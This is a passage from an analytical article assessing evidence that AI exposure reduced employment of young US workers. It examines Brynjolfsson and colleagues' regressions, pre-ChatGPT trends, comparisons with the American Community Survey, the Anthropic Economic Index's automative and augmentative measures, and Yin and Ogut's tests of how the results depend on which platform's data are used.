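How to interpret this result depends on what the degree share represents. It may be a confounder, standing in for something that harmed young workers in exposed jobs independently of AI. For example, students who spent part of their education in lockdown may have learned less, and employers may have become less willing to hire them. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the harm would be greater there even if nobody used AI. In that case, the estimate that controls for degree share is the better one.

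But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are best at replacing codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach in a classroom. New graduates have plenty of this knowledge but little practical experience. If AI hurts them for that reason, holding the degree share constant removes part of the effect that the regression should measure.

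Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.09 and −0.18 as the two ends of a range. The range accounts only for uncertainty about education, so another confounder could put the true effect of AI outside it.

The data also offer few direct comparisons between occupations with similar shares of graduates but different AI exposure. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a degree share above 35%, so accountants, for instance, have no counterpart there. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall and differed little by exposure. The AI explanation does not easily account for this, because graduate jobs are where one would expect exposure to matter. In occupations where fewer than 30% have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to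 age 30. Poor schooling among graduates does not easily explain that result.

### Trends before ChatGPT

If AI caused the gap, employment in exposed and less exposed occupations should have moved roughly together before November 2022. In the 2025 versions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure "did not meaningfully predict" young workers' employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic, but they corrected this claim in the 2026 version.

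Using data from firms with records back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues now report that employment of young workers in quintile 5 rose by about 13 percentage points relative to quintile 1 between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise by about November 2022, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

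Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. That is a good argument against simple reversion, but it does not show that anything changed when ChatGPT came out. Relative employment fell 13 points in the 29 months or so before November 2022 and 17 points in the 43 months after it, roughly 0.4 points a month in both periods. The causes may well differ, since the first period includes the reopening of restaurants and hotels, which hire many young people for less exposed jobs. But it would be hard to pick out the month of ChatGPT's release from the relative employment series alone, without dates.

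Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another paper that found early weakness, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026).

### National data

All these tests use data from ADP's clients, and the gap may be smaller at other firms. The Current Population Survey is too small to show whether it is, because it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use the American Community Survey, a much larger annual Census Bureau survey whose latest data are for 2024.

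In the survey, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points lower in quintile 5 than in quintile 1. The confidence interval for this gap runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which includes zero. The ADP gap over the same period is −13.2 points, far outside that interval. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match ADP more closely, barely changes the results.

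The comparison by sector, again in percentage points, shows where the two sources part:

| Sector | ADP gap | Survey gap | Survey 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
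| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |

The close agreement in the first row matters because that row covers the office jobs at the centre of the debate. But Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this sector group the most sensitive to interest rates, so the agreement confirms the decline without showing what caused it.

In ADP's sample, 34% of young workers are in this group, compared with 22% in the survey, but that explains little of the overall difference. Weighting ADP's sector gaps by the survey's employment shares gives a gap of about −11 points, still five times the survey's figure. Most of the difference is within sectors, especially education, health and public administration.

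The survey gap may be smaller than ADP's partly because of a change in the survey's weights. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly to improve the count of migrants, and this changed how much weight each respondent receives. The Bureau advises against comparing totals across years, which this test does. Without the weights, the survey gap roughly doubles, to −4.7 points, but that is still little more than a third of ADP's.

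Government records that don't depend on a household survey provide some support. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which break down employment and hiring by age and industry. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker finds a similar pattern by age and AI exposure, with fewer young people entering entry-level jobs and only a limited role for interest rates. However, Tucker's data also show differences in trend before ChatGPT. The comparison is between industries, so it can't separate a hospital's receptionists from its nurses, as the ADP records can.

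## Where AI use automates and where it augments

If AI caused the gap, young workers should have fared worse in occupations where AI does the work itself than in those where it helps a person do the work. The exclusions and controls can't test this, and neither can GPT-4 β, which measures only how much time a language model could save. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore use the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, publishes data on which work tasks people use Claude for and how they use it.

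### From conversations to occupations

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) built the index from one million conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude's website during one week in December 2024. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations and worked only with the totals.

Claude first screened out conversations unrelated to any occupation, then matched each remaining conversation to one task in O\*NET, the database that GPT-4 β is based on. The list of 19,530 tasks was too long for the model to process at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude picked a broad group, then a narrower one inside it, then a task. The researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users.

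Claude also labelled how each user was working with it:

| Label | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automative | Asking Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automative | Pasting in a faulty script, then each new error message |
| Task iteration | Augmentative | Drafting a marketing strategy together, then asking for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentative | Asking how neural networks work |
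| Validation | Augmentative | Asking Claude to check a database query the user has written |

Claude's sixth option was "none of the above", which it was instructed to choose "liberally". Of the conversations in the other five groups, 43% were automative and 57% augmentative.

When Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand, they found the assigned task acceptable in 86% of cases. In a similar check, they agreed with 90.7% of the automative and augmentative labels. The line between the two groups is less reliable than these figures suggest. Someone who spends an afternoon passing error messages back to Claude is quite involved in the work, but this use is labelled automative. People may also rewrite Claude's answers after they leave the chat, so Handa and colleagues think the true augmentative share may be higher.

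To get from tasks to occupations, the index adds up the conversations for each occupation's tasks. If several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of its conversations. Take the invented permit clerk again, with these made-up counts:

| Task | Conversations credited to the clerk | Automative | Augmentative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to applicants | 300 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
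| Translate public notices (200 conversations, shared with one other occupation) | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Search the town's files (8 conversations, too few to count) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 220 | 130 | 50 |

The clerk's automative share is 220 / 400 = 55%, and the augmentative share is 130 / 400 = 32.5%. Some conversations are neither automative nor augmentative, so an occupation can score low on both scales.

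### Employment along the two scales

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations separately by automative share, by augmentative share and by overall use relative to the number of people in the occupation. Their main results use the March 2025 release of the index. They also pool three later releases, from September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, which add use through Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. In the August 2026 version they write "complementary" instead of "augmentative", because "labour-augmenting" already has a different technical meaning in growth economics.

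With the March 2025 release, the chart for overall use looks much like the one for GPT-4 β. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the highest automative shares. The automative scale has four levels instead of five because more than a fifth of the occupations with enough data have a share of zero. Employment growth shows no clear order across the augmentative quintiles, and the top quintile is among the fastest growing.

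These are some of the occupations at each end:

| Scale and release | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Automative, March 2025 | Maintenance workers, marketing managers, production supervisors, nursing assistants | Business operations specialists, accountants, office supervisors, receptionists |
| Augmentative, March 2025 | Production supervisors, freight labourers, welders, bank tellers | Chief executives, maintenance workers, registered nurses, sales representatives |
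| Automative, later releases | Maintenance workers, production supervisors, home health aides, mental health social workers | Business operations specialists, customer service representatives, sales managers, accountants |
| Augmentative, later releases | Production supervisors, administrative services managers, food service managers, insurance underwriters | Chief executives, marketing managers, office supervisors, computer and information systems managers |

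The occupations at the top of the automative scale are plausible, since accountants, receptionists and customer service staff do many tasks that someone could hand entirely to a chatbot. The top of the augmentative scale is odder, because maintenance workers rank high in the March 2025 release, but many people who ask Claude about a broken boiler are probably householders. Hospitals may also have hired more nurses for reasons unrelated to AI, which would raise employment in the top quintile whether or not Claude helps nurses.

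Office supervisors are among the most automative occupations in the first release and among the most augmentative in the later ones. These rankings can be consistent, because an occupation can rank high on both scales if few of its conversations are classified as "none of the above". The two scales therefore don't separate the occupations that AI replaces from those it helps.

The index also records use by state. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided each state's Claude use by the size of its labour force and grouped the states into four tiers. Among occupations in the most exposed quintile, as measured by GPT-4 β, employment of young workers fell most in the top tier, by about 19%, and least in the bottom tier. This fits the AI explanation, but states with high Claude use may also have more of the technology and finance jobs that weakened for other reasons. Comparing firms that adopted AI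 with firms that didn't would provide better evidence, but ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so the researchers can't link them to outside data on adoption.

### The three measures in one regression

Occupations with a lot of Claude use also tend to have high automative shares, so the charts can't separate the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore run a long-difference regression that includes all three measures. Each coefficient is the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure, holding the other two constant. Standard errors are in brackets.

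| Age | Automative, March 2025 | Automative, later releases | Augmentative, March 2025 | Augmentative, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.098 (0.018) | −0.084 (0.014) | 0.016 (0.021) | −0.010 (0.019) |
| 26–30 | −0.036 (0.013) | −0.041 (0.011) | 0.010 (0.019) | −0.002 (0.015) |
| 31–34 | −0.017 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.009) | 0.014 (0.015) | −0.001 (0.013) |
| 35–40 | −0.014 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.014) | −0.012 (0.010) |
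| 41–49 | −0.008 (0.010) | −0.008 (0.008) | 0.024 (0.010) | 0.024 (0.008) |
| 50+ | −0.006 (0.009) | −0.004 (0.007) | 0.015 (0.008) | 0.014 (0.006) |

Among young workers, each additional standard deviation of automative use is associated with growth about 10 percentage points lower in the March 2025 release and about 8 points lower in the later ones. The augmentative coefficient is close to zero in both cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the two coefficients don't overlap in either case, so the difference between them is unlikely to be noise. The coefficient on overall use for young workers is small, negative and not significant at the 5% level (−0.029 and −0.023).

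The automative coefficient shrinks with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. The augmentative coefficient is positive for workers aged 41 to 49, at +0.024 in both releases, and slightly smaller for those over 50. These gains are about a quarter the size of the young workers' loss. For young workers, augmentative use is not associated with a decline in employment, but the table gives no evidence that it raises employment.

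Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age gradient their "most direct evidence on mechanism". They suspect AI replaces the codified knowledge that beginners mostly rely on and makes practical experience more valuable. If so, automative use should hurt beginners and augmentative use should help experienced staff, which is roughly the pattern in the table. They also argue that rival explanations don't predict this pattern. Higher interest rates might cut office hiring, but it isn't obvious why they would cut it more where people hand Claude whole tasks than where people use it to learn.

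The second argument is stronger than the first, because a hiring freeze for any reason would produce an age gradient. If accountancy firms and call centres froze hiring because of interest rates or outsourcing, the automative coefficient would be negative for young workers and near zero for everyone else, as it is in the table. The case that AI is responsible therefore rests mostly on the difference between automative and augmentative use, so it depends on how well the index measures them.

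### Thin data and a missing control

Many occupations have very little Claude use to measure. In the two lowest augmentative quintiles, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% and 0.09% of conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the other three. In a sample of one million conversations, 0.01% is only 100, spread over all of an occupation's tasks. A high share of those are "none of the above". The bottom of the augmentative scale therefore consists mainly of occupations where people hardly use Claude, not ones where Claude replaces workers. On the automative scale, the average occupation's share of conversations rises from 0.05% at the lowest level to 0.73% at the highest, so that chart may partly repeat the one for overall use.

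Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply by redrawing both charts without the occupations that have no Claude use or are in the lowest fifth for overall use. The results are similar, which makes it less likely that these occupations produce the pattern. But they don't do the same for the joint regression, which covers 621 to 675 occupations depending on the age group. That is slightly more than the 608 to 671 in the main long difference, so the regression appears to include the occupations with little use.

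The augmentative result also weakens in the charts from later data releases. Young workers' employment still falls with automative share and overall use, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the augmentative gradient as "mixed". The evidence that automative use goes with declining employment is therefore stronger than the evidence that augmentative use goes with flat or rising employment.

The joint regression doesn't control for education, which matters because doing so halves the main estimate. A related test suggests how adding this control might change the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a language model, to score how much ADP's job titles rely on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant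 after controlling for the share of workers with a degree. The link between tacit knowledge and faster employment growth among experienced workers held with the same control.

The automative coefficient might also persist in a regression that controls for education. Receptionists rank high on the automative scale and mostly don't need degrees, so the scale is not just a measure of education. But without that regression, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' argument that education doesn't predict the automative pattern remains untested.

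### Chats are not staffing decisions

The labels describe what one user does in one conversation, whereas the employment data reflect what firms decide about whole jobs, so a conversation's label may not match its effect on employment. Suppose a senior marketing manager used to ask a junior colleague for first drafts and now works through them with Claude. The conversation is task iteration, so it counts as augmentative, but the firm may no longer need the junior colleague. An accountant who has Claude format a report is using it automatively, but the only effect may be a shorter workday for the accountant.

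The people in the conversations may not be typical of the occupation, or even work in it. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations left after screening were not for work, although most of these still matched an occupational task. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own diet is counted under dietitians. The original sample also left out business customers, whose use is probably most closely tied to staffing decisions.

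Matching conversations to tasks adds another distortion. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites work by Bick and colleagues that compares chat data with a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task of editing written material, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task. The correlation between the chat-based and survey-based measures was below 0.4.

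### Swapping the platform

Yin and Ogut tested how much results depend on whose conversations a researcher uses to measure AI exposure. They ran a difference-in-differences regression, which compares how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, on 13.1 million annual records of American workers aged 16 to 64 from the 2015 to 2024 rounds of the American Community Survey. They ran it ten times, changing only the exposure measure. The measures came from consumer use of Claude, business use through the API, and Microsoft Copilot.

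All ten employment coefficients were negative. For the eight measures that Yin and Ogut did not adjust to match the workforce, the coefficients ranged from −0.12 to −0.22 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, so the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Even within consumer Claude, the coefficient nearly doubled in size between the December 2024 and February 2026 data.

The sign changed in a further comparison, which used a score by Massenkoff and McCrory that combines Claude use with the task ratings behind GPT-4 β. These are the coefficients from the February 2026 data, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

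| Users | Claude use alone | Combined with task ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | −0.222 (0.042) | −0.076 (0.043) |
| Businesses, through the API | −0.152 (0.033) | +0.055 (0.044) |

Yin and Ogut found the same reversal in the two earlier releases that report both channels, and attribute it to who the users are. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 3.4% of American employment, but 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of API conversations. This explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds because it appears only with the combined score, none of the positive coefficients is statistically significant, and the number of worker records varies between the regressions.

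When Yin and Ogut weighted occupations in the combined score by employment instead of by share of conversations, the coefficient shrank by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010. The Copilot coefficient shrank by 42% and remained significant. For workers under 25, the coefficient was positive for the combined score and negative for Copilot.

The choice of platform mattered even more when Yin and Ogut used the measures to predict official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with projected growth 1.50 percentage points lower using Copilot data and 1.74 points higher using ChatGPT data, although the ChatGPT data covered only broad groups of occupations.

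Yin and Ogut conclude that platform data measure augmentation among users better than substitution in the workforce. If a firm replaces its junior clerks with AI, those clerks no longer have conversations that the index can count.

This criticism doesn't affect the 19% headline figure, because GPT-4 β uses no platform data. It applies only partly to the automative share, which Yin and Ogut did not test. An occupation's automative share doesn't rise just because it has many Claude users. But the share does depend on which of its workers use Claude and for which tasks, and Yin and Ogut's reweighting can't correct for that. The automative coefficient for young workers held up fairly well when Brynjolfsson and colleagues moved to the later releases, which include API use, though all of those conversations came from one company's users.
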